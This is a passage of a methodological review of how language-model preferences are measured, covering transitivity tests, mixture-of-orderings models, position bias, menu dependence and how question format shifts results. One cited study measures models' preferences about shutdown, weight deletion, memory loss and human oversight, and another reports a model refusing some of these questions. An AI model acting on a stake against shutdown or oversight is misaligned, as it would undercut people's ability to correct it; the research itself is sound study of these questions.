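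4. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from this curve, with as many calls per pair as in the real data, and compute the deficit of each.

If the real deficit is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, random noise around one set of scores is unlikely to explain it. Because the curve's shape is not fixed in advance, the result does not depend on choosing Bradley-Terry or Thurstone.

The pooled answers failed this test in nearly every combination of model and task. Pooling different wordings could itself cause violations, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each combination of wording and order, and the excess remained significant. Its median ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. An excess of 0.01 means the average shortfall per triple was one percentage point larger than noise would produce. With many repeats, the test can detect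 departures too small to matter for most uses of a ranking.

A violation of strong stochastic transitivity doesn't rule out a single ordering, because one ordering with a different amount of noise for each item can also produce it. Chawla and colleagues' conclusion that no single ordering can explain the choices therefore goes further than the test supports. The simulation also relies on an approximation. A curve based on win rates can't reproduce every model with one score per item, because the same gap in score can produce as little as half the difference in win rate at the top of the ranking as in the middle.

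Some of the choices cannot fit any single ordering. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Giving each person a different variance cannot produce a circular triad like this among majority choices. The average deficit does not distinguish such violations from milder ones.

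### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model may switch between several orderings, each consistent on its own. In their mixture model, each call draws ordering k with probability π_k, and the model then picks i over j with probability

α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(λᵢₖ − λⱼₖ)).

Here λᵢₖ is the latent score of item i in ordering k, and α_k is the chance that the model answers at random. The overall probability of picking i over j is the average of the probabilities for each ordering, weighted by π_k.

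Mixing consistent orderings can produce a circular triad, as the three lists of limerick, mortgage and dinners show. The same thing happens in Condorcet's voting paradox, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A although every voter has a consistent ranking. But a mixture can explain a circular triad only if the preferences in it are weak enough. Any one ordering agrees with at most two of the three preferences, so in a mixture the three probabilities add up to at most 2. If a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A 90% of the time each, the total is 2.7 and no mixture of orderings fits.

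The researchers allowed up to five orderings and measured the effective number as exp(−Σ π_k log π_k). This equals 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 2 if two orderings have equal weight. They also fitted the mixture to people's answers to the car dilemmas and found orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, or an effective number of about 2.6. The largest protected children and pregnant women, and the second protected doctors and executives. The language models gave these results:

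| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

*The fitting procedure did not settle reliably.

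One ordering was enough, or nearly enough, in nine of the 28 cases. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering in the car dilemmas had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with the largest human ordering. But a single ordering is not necessarily a good one. Chawla and colleagues suggest that, on half-lives, models with little knowledge settle on one uninformative ranking, while models with partial knowledge switch between several.

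All nine cases still failed the test of strong stochastic transitivity. OLMo's answers about half-lives had a median excess of 0.077, among the largest in the study, yet the fitted mixture had only one ordering. Something other than switching between orderings, such as noise that differs from item to item, must explain the violations in that case.

To check whether the extra orderings improve predictions, the researchers split the pairs into five groups and predicted the choices in each group using models fitted to the other four. In most cases, the mixture predicted these held-out choices at least as well as Bradley-Terry, with or without random answers added. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives. They were small or absent for jokes and cities, even though the fitted mixture had more than one ordering in nine of those 14 cases. An effective number above 1 is therefore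 weak evidence of multiple orderings unless the held-out predictions also improve.

Forced choices also provide little information about which orderings a mixture contains. Because each call is separate, the data determine only the overall probability for each pair. An equal mixture of the order limerick, mortgage, dinners and its reverse gives 50% for every pair, as does an equal mixture of limerick, dinners, mortgage and its reverse, or answering at random. With 50 items and a prior, the method has more information, and in simulations it recovered up to four orderings well. It did worse when the orderings were similar or when most answers were random.

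The researchers fitted the mixture to answers pooled over all four wordings, so some of its orderings could come from particular wordings. Violations also occur within each wording, so wording is not the whole explanation, but it could be part of it.

Unlike separate pairwise comparisons, ranked lists can show which preferences occur together, provided the model keeps to one ordering while it writes each list. For example, a set of lists that alternates between "limerick, mortgage, dinners" and the reverse order differs from a set in random order, although both give 50% for every pair.

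### Do more capable models contradict themselves less?

Mazeika and colleagues found that circular triads become rarer as models grow. They sampled triples from the choices of 23 models over 500 outcomes, and the probability of a circular triad fell below 1% for the largest models. A single set of scores also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

Wang and colleagues found the same trend in choices that the models had to act on. Among 20 models answering real and synthetic questions, the more capable ones tended to have a lower probability of circular triads, with a correlation of −0.67 between that probability and a general index of capability.

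Position bias accounts for part of this trend. If the options are shown in random order, a model that always picks the first one is effectively choosing at random, so a quarter of its triples will be circular on average. When Wang and colleagues left out models that favoured one position at least 76% of the time, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions. For work tasks it weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance with only 13 models left. Models that reason before answering had less position bias, with an average of 94 Elo points on questions compared with 230 for models that do not reason.

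Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a model with circular choices incoherent, whatever the cause. That is reasonable for predicting how the model behaves, but contradictions caused by the order in which the tasks are presented are weak evidence of how it ranks them.

More decisive choices also produce fewer circular triads, even when the ordering stays the same. Suppose three options follow Bradley-Terry and neighbouring options are 0.5 points apart. If the model answers each pair once, the triple is circular 21% of the time. Widening the gaps to 2 points reduces this to 2.8%. Wang and colleagues found that preferences become stronger as models become more capable, so fewer circular triads may partly reflect firmer choices rather than a better fit to one set of scores.

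*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* compares how often eight models made circular choices with two simulated baselines. Each model made 20,000 choices among 200 films. Depending on the model, 3.8% to 12.7% of the triples that could be circular were circular, compared with 25% for coin flips and 16.1% to 19.9% for answers simulated from each model's fitted Bradley-Terry scores. Both simulations used the same pairs as the real data, so the study's focus on closely matched films does not explain the difference.

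The study concludes that the choices are more coherent than Bradley-Terry assumes, and tests of strong stochastic transitivity showed the same pattern. The results of Chawla and colleagues seem to contradict this because the two studies use very different standards. The film study ran its models at temperature 0, where they repeated the same answer at least 96% of the time on average. A Bradley-Terry simulation draws every answer at random, which adds noise that is nearly absent from these models' answers. Real choices can therefore contain fewer contradictions than the simulated ones and still include stable contradictions that no ranking explains.

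In the film study, scores fitted to four fifths of the pairs predicted 69% to 83% of the held-out choices. This was 82% to 90% of the highest accuracy possible given how consistently each model chose, so a single ranking captured most of the pattern in the choices, but not all of it.

### How both results can be true

A model can have very few circular triads and still fail a test of whether a single set of scores fits its choices. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about cities are an example. Chawla and colleagues found that two of its orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third among the 50 cities, while the ordering with the largest weight put it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States.

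To simplify, suppose the other 59% of answers all follow the largest ordering, and all cities except Denver keep the same relative order. Then 38 cities rank below Denver in one ordering and above it in the other. For any two of these cities, the model always picks the higher-ranked one, X, over the lower-ranked one, Y. It picks each of them over Denver 59% of the time.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be 100%, so the triple falls short by 41 percentage points. Of the 19,600 triples, 703 fall short in this way, so the average shortfall across all triples is about 0.015. The median excess in the real data for this model and task was 0.017. With enough repeated calls, a researcher would confidently reject the hypothesis that the choices come from a single set of scores with identical noise.

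But the majority choices contain no circular triads, because Denver loses to each of the 38 cities more often than it wins. Even if the researcher asked about each pair only once, fewer than 1% of the triples would be circular on average, much like the rate Mazeika and colleagues found for their largest models. Those models may therefore also have more than one ordering. Chawla and colleagues tested no model larger than 35 billion parameters, so their study does not settle whether they do.

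A single ordering in which Denver's score has an unusually large variance could produce similar results. Under that ordering, however, Denver would lose more often to the larger cities than to the smaller ones, while under the mixture it loses to all 38 cities at the same rate of 59%. If the model can order 50 cities reliably, repeated ranked lists would show the difference more directly. Denver would appear either near the top or near the bottom under the mixture, and mostly somewhere in between under the single ordering.

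## Whether the form of the question changes the preference

Any measurement of a preference contains random error, which varies from call to call and shrinks as a researcher averages more calls. The form of the question can also push the answers in one direction. Its form includes the wording, the order of the options and the kind of answer it allows, and repeating the same question repeats the same push. If a researcher uses F forms and asks each one R times, and the forms push independently of each other, the error in the average has a variance of

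V_form/F + V_noise/(F × R),

where V_form is the variance between forms and V_noise is the variance between repeated calls. Raising R shrinks only the second term.

Changing the form of a question can change a model's answer far more often than repeating the question does, so repetition alone can make the model look more reliable than it is. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial decision model, on comparisons from political science. When the researchers resent 493 requests unchanged, Jev picked the same winner in 98.6% of cases. When they reversed the order of the options, the winner changed in about 8.5% of cases in one test and 8.8% in another.

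### Position bias in forced choices

Position bias persists in capable models. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original research design with a version that contained a planted flaw, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest order effects. When it picked the original in only one of the two orders, it identified the flaw in its explanation for that choice 92% of the time. It could evidently recognize the flaw in most of these cases, but it still picked the flawed design when the order changed.

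Position bias matters most for close choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how often models picked the same position after the two options were swapped. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one option was plainly better. It happened 14% of the time when each option had some advantage, and 42% of the time when the options were equal in value. The last figure is hard to interpret, because a model choosing at random would pick the same position half the time.

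One remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. Another is to fit a bias term along with the scores, as Wang and colleagues did. To see how they differ, suppose the limerick leads the mortgage by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the model adds b points to whichever option comes first:

| Bias b | Limerick wins when first | Limerick wins when second | Average | Lead implied by the average |
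|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 99.3% | 4.7% | 52% | 0.08 |

Averaging the choice rates from the two orders ranks the tasks correctly but understates the lead. Including a term for position bias, b, in the analysis recovers the full lead. With b = 2, the log-odds of picking the limerick are 3 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second. The lead is half their sum, 1, and the bias is half their difference, 2. The same calculation works in principle with b = 4, but the limerick is then picked 99.3% of the time when it comes first, and the researcher needs a great many calls to distinguish that rate from 100%.

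The bias may also differ from pair to pair, which a single term cannot capture. Jev favoured the second option in one of the two political science tests and showed almost no bias in the other. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% of the time in one run of a comparison and 49% in another run on the same day. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, instead estimates a separate error rate for each order, which requires comparing the same texts repeatedly.

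Neither remedy works when the model's answer doesn't depend on the options at all. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, showed models 1,508 pairs of sentences and asked whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2. The table gives the probability that each model identified the more stereotypical sentence:

| Model | That sentence first | That sentence second | Average |
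|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 1.000 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning | 0.353 | 0.939 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.826 | 0.807 | 0.82 |

With reasoning on, Qwen answered yes to nearly every question, and its average of 0.50 made this look like indifference. With reasoning off, it distinguished the sentences fairly well, although it leaned toward no. Reasoning doesn't have this effect in every model, since Wang and colleagues found less position bias in models that reason.

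Repeating the same test more times would not have exposed the habit. On another set of questions, Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that rerunning the test changed 0.52% of decisions, while swapping two of the options changed up to 72.6% for some models and topics.

Apparent position bias may also be a bias toward a letter, because the first option is usually labelled A. For one decision model, Clef-flash, swapping the letters while leaving the texts in place changed 3.1% of choices on one topic, almost as many as swapping the texts (3.2%). For another, Laya, swapping the letters changed 8.7% of choices and swapping the texts changed 28.8%, so most of its bias was related to position. Chawla and colleagues use random labels, which help to separate the two biases.

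### When a third option changes the order of two

Ranked lists add a further problem, called menu dependence, in which the order of A and B may change when C is added to the list. Suppose a model picks the limerick about a cat over the mortgage explanation 60% of the time. The researcher adds a limerick about a dog and asks for the model's favourite of the three. If the model in effect chooses between a poem and an explanation, it still picks the explanation 40% of the time and picks each limerick 30% of the time. The explanation is now the most frequent favourite, although the model still picks the cat limerick more often in a forced choice between those two.

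This breaks Luce's choice axiom, which Plackett-Luce assumes. The axiom requires the cat limerick to remain one and a half times as popular as the mortgage, whatever other options are offered. Economists call this violation the red bus/blue bus problem, because adding a blue bus to a choice between a car and a red bus mostly takes passengers from the red bus. TrueSkill similarly assumes that each option has one latent score, whatever else is on the list. Bradley-Terry avoids the problem by using forced choices, which have no third option.

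The size of the error depends on how the researcher analyzes the lists. If the model ranks all three tasks in the same way, both limericks come above the mortgage in 60% of lists. Splitting the lists into implied pairs correctly shows the cat limerick beating the mortgage 60% of the time. A Plackett-Luce fit to the same lists gives the cat limerick twice the mortgage's worth, which implies a 67% chance of beating it.

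Other additions to a list could reverse the order it implies for a pair. People often like an option more when they also see a clearly worse version of it. If a model did the same, adding "explain how a mortgage works, entirely in legal Latin" might lift the ordinary mortgage task above the limerick. No method of fitting the lists would then recover the order that the forced choices gave.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether changing one answer in a list reverses a model's ranking of the other two. Two Llama 3 models ranked chatbot answers A, B and C, and then A, B and D. Replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 10.5% of cases for the 8B model and 7.1% for the 70B model. These rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5% when the changed answer was first in the list instead of last. Some of these reversals may be noise, because the test did not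 measure how often a model reverses A and B when it ranks the same list twice.

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) asked Jev to classify short texts, mostly customer requests, and tracked the log-odds between the correct label and its strongest rival. Adding one label typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.52 points on the two main sets of requests, compared with measured noise of 0.15 to 0.17. Even added labels that received almost no probability had this effect. A shift of 0.3 turns a probability of 70% into about 63% or 76%. With 255 labels, the typical shift reached about one point.

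These results come from classification, so the size of the effect on preferences remains unknown. An unrelated label shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23 points, while a paraphrase of the rival shifted them by 0.43 to 0.52. This pattern suggests a risk for TrueSkill-based batch ranking, which puts options with similar scores in the same list. If similar tasks get similar scores, near-duplicates will keep appearing together in later rounds, where they may distort each other's results most. Assigning options to lists at random would let many of these effects average out. Repeatedly ranking all the options in one list would not, because each option would always have the same companions.

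Rajput and colleagues also found that putting up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions in the same call changed the average probability of a choice by less than 0.001. If this held for preference questions, a researcher could send many forced choices in one call without menu dependence, which would remove much of the advantage of lists. But Jev scores its answers in parallel. When a model writes its answers one after another, each answer can depend on the earlier ones, which may make it more consistent with them.

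### Five ways of asking about the same outcomes

Position and menu are details of a single format, whereas *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) compared entire formats. Published measurements of model preferences disagree, but no two had used the same options, models and format, so nobody could tell which of these caused the disagreement. Hung kept the options and models fixed and changed only the format.

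The options were 15 outcomes that might matter to a model's welfare, such as shutdown, losing its memory between conversations, human oversight and being able to leave a distressing conversation. Eight models faced them in five formats:

- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a prediction of which outcome the model would choose
- a points game in which one option also carries a cost, graded in numbers, to find the level at which the model gives up the points
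- the same game with the cost graded in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome the model would trade for another

Hung repeated each measurement five times, which gave 11,400 scored answers. A statistical method called generalizability theory then divided the variation in the scores among its sources:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Order common to all models and formats | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
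| A model's own order, stable across formats | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Order common to all models but specific to a format | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| A model's own order, specific to a format | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Noise between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The main result uses only the two rows about a model's own order, which describe how models differ from one another. Of the variance in those two rows, 87.6% depended on the format (0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279)). In simulated data with no format effect, the same calculation gave 27.8% on average and at most 44.2%.

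The generalizability coefficient is the share of the differences between measured rankings that would be expected to reappear if someone repeated the study with new formats and new calls. It runs from 0, when nothing would reappear, to 1, when everything would. For five formats with five repeats each, it is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348.

Doubling the number of repeats raises the coefficient only to 0.378, while doubling the number of formats raises it to 0.516. With unlimited repeats, the coefficient would reach only 0.42 for the same five formats and 0.12 for a single format. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats. This projection assumes that new formats would differ from each other as much as the first five do, so 38 small variations on a forced choice would not be enough.

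The coefficients for individual outcomes varied widely around the average. They were 0.89 for attitudes to human oversight and 0.77 for attitudes to criticism, but zero for four outcomes, including deletion of the model's weights, memory across conversations and leaving a distressing conversation. Reliable measurements of preferences about these outcomes would be useful, because Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of retired models and lets some models end distressing conversations. A zero means only that these formats showed no stable difference between models, not that models are indifferent to these outcomes.

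The study has important limits. Hung had to drop three of the eight models (Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and its variant Hermes 3.1 70B) because the main analysis requires a score in every cell of the design. Hermes gave usable answers to only 37% of the questions. Claude refused 18%, and it answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score, which left no ranking to analyse.

The scores were also in different units, such as points on a scale of costs and rates of exchange, so Hung standardized them within each combination of model and format before comparing them. This makes the orderings comparable but discards any difference in the overall strength of a model's preferences. It also doesn't make the questions equivalent. Preferring one outcome to another is different from giving up points to avoid an outcome, so part of the 87.6% may come from asking about different things.

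The agreement between formats fits that reading. Averaged over all eight models, the correlation was 0.99 between the forced choices and the predicted choices, and 0.86 between the two points games. The correlation between the forced choices and the points games was 0.01 for the game with costs in numbers and −0.29 for the game with costs in words. Hung acknowledges that the negative figure might come from a scoring error in the word-based game, but the headline share stays between 81% and 93% when any one format is left out.

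The study shows that the form of a question can matter a great deal. But none of its five formats involved ranking a list, so it does not show whether ranking and pairwise comparison give different answers.

### A study in which pairs and lists agreed

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, February 2026) compared pairwise choices with ranking. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute asked five frontier models about 72 possible recipients of donations. In the forced choices, each model chose which of two recipients had the more positive impact on the world. It answered all 2,556 pairs five times in alternating order, for 12,780 calls per model. Each model also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single list, five times with the order shuffled, because the models could not handle all 72 at once.

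The rankings from pairs and from lists had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 in every model. Preference scores had almost no correlation with alphabetical order (0.06 to 0.09), so the models were not simply ranking the options alphabetically. When the models were asked for an alphabetical order, their answers in pairs and lists agreed almost perfectly, so they could carry out both tasks reliably.

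Five calls reproduced most of an order that had taken thousands. This is the best direct evidence for lists. It doesn't necessarily contradict Hung's result, because Slama and colleagues changed the format of the answer but kept nearly the same question, about good done in the world. Hung changed the question along with the format, and the two formats with nearly the same question also gave results that agreed.

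A correlation within one model also reflects its whole ranking, including preferences that all models share, whereas Hung's 87.6% excludes shared preferences. If all five models rank a famous medical charity above an obscure lobby group, both formats will show this and the correlation will be high, even if the formats give different results for how the models differ from one another. Subtracting the five models' average ranking from each model's own ranking before comparing the formats would test whether the formats give similar results for those differences.

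The choice of statistic does not explain the whole gap, however. Hung's variances can also be used to estimate agreement within a single model. Without noise, the expected correlation between rankings from two of the five formats is

(0.1883 + 0.0279) / (0.1883 + 0.0279 + 0.3124 + 0.1963) ≈ 0.30.

This is still far below 0.91. The options being compared probably explain some of the remaining gap, since training data contains much more about organizations and the good they do than about whether a language model should mind losing its memory. Refusals may also contribute. Slama and colleagues used prompts that discouraged refusals and repeated failed requests up to 100 times, which gave nearly complete data but may have forced some choices where the model would otherwise have refused.

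The criterion also limits what the agreement proves. Judging which organization does more good is not the same as preferring it.

### Ratings, structured answers and free text

The format of a model's answer can change the scores. In March 2026, Robert Gambee tested this with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Do LLMs have stable preferences*. In one version, the models answered in free text and another model identified the choice. In the other, they had to fill in a structured field with one of the two options. Both versions used five wordings.

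Gambee set the score for doing nothing at zero. The same tasks scored above zero in both versions, and the same tasks scored below it, but the sizes of the scores sometimes differed by more than sampling error could explain. Free text let the models both reason and refuse, so the test doesn't show which of these caused the difference. Because every score is relative to doing nothing, a change in the appeal of that option would also shift all the other scores. With only twelve tasks, five of them seriously harmful, the two versions could fairly easily agree on which tasks fall below zero.

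*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared question formats on a much larger scale. It gave 35 versions of open models 5,144 situations, such as everyday dilemmas and conflicts over the use of AI. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs in both orders, and wrote a response of its own. Software then estimated how strongly each set of answers supported ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, and ranked the values for each format.

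For the 17 versions with complete data, the median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and forced choices, 0.50 between forced choices and free text, and 0.43 between ratings and free text. A standard values questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.04 with free text. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, chose a different response in all eight of its forced choices, and in free text wrote mainly about legal options and safety.

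The free-text figures are less reliable than the others. The main scoring program found no value in almost half the written answers, and no model had enough scorable text in all four sets of situations to meet the study's standard. Forced choices also suggest a closer link to free text than the value rankings do, since all 17 versions that qualified for this test preferred their own written answer to the prepared ones, usually by a wide margin. They may have recognized their own style, but the result weakens the case that changing preferences alone explain the weak correlations.

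Position bias appeared here too, in all 18 versions with enough data. Ten leaned towards the first option and eight towards the second. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore report a separate result for each format instead of averaging them. Their study has no ranked lists either, so it doesn't settle whether to use pairs or lists.

### Comparing pairs and lists at equal cost

A direct test would use the same models, options, wording and amount of resources for each method. No published study appears to have done this with a model's own preferences. Slama and colleagues used far more resources on pairs than on lists. Haak and Schaer compared the resources each method used, but mainly in a simulation without position bias or menu dependence. Their tests with real models used only one prompt wording per task.

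With 25 tasks, the experiment could work as follows:

1. Ask about all 300 pairs in both orders. This takes 600 calls and contains 1,200 task descriptions.
2. Ask for 240 ranked lists of five, which also contain 1,200 descriptions. The design that covers every pair needs 30 lists, so the budget allows eight rounds. Reassign the tasks to new lists in each round and shuffle every list.
3. Use the same criterion and the same reasoning setting in both formats, and record refusals separately. If the models reason before answering, match the total bill instead of the number of descriptions.
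4. Repeat both measurements from the start, so that each method produces two independent rankings.
5. Set aside some extra calls to send a sample of lists twice unchanged and twice with one task replaced. If the other tasks change order more often after a replacement, the excess is menu dependence.

If the list format caused no problems of its own, the 240 lists should measure preferences better than the 600 forced choices. When a model has only weak preferences, ranking a list of five gives about as much information as 5.4 independent forced choices, so 240 lists would give as much as nearly 1,300. The experiment would show whether the effects of the format cancel this advantage.

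The repeats are needed to separate noise from the effect of the format. Let r_P be the correlation between the two rankings from pairs, r_L the correlation between the two from lists, and r_PL the average correlation between a ranking from pairs and one from lists. An estimate of the agreement without noise is

r_PL / √(r_P × r_L).

Suppose r_P is 0.90, r_L is 0.95 and r_PL is 0.83. The estimate is then 0.83/√0.855, or about 0.90, so some disagreement would remain however many calls the researcher made. If r_PL were 0.92, the estimate would be about 0.99, and noise would explain nearly all the disagreement. Slama and colleagues do not report how consistent each method's own results were, so their 0.91 could fit either case.

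A model that fell back on a fixed default order would also rank consistently, so the researcher should test how well each ranking predicts new forced choices and new lists. Testing only on pairs would favour the ranking from pairs. The researcher could also test the rankings on choices that the model has to carry out, as Wang and colleagues did. If lists predicted these choices as well as pairs did with the same amount of computation, there would be little reason to use pairs, except to look for circular triads.
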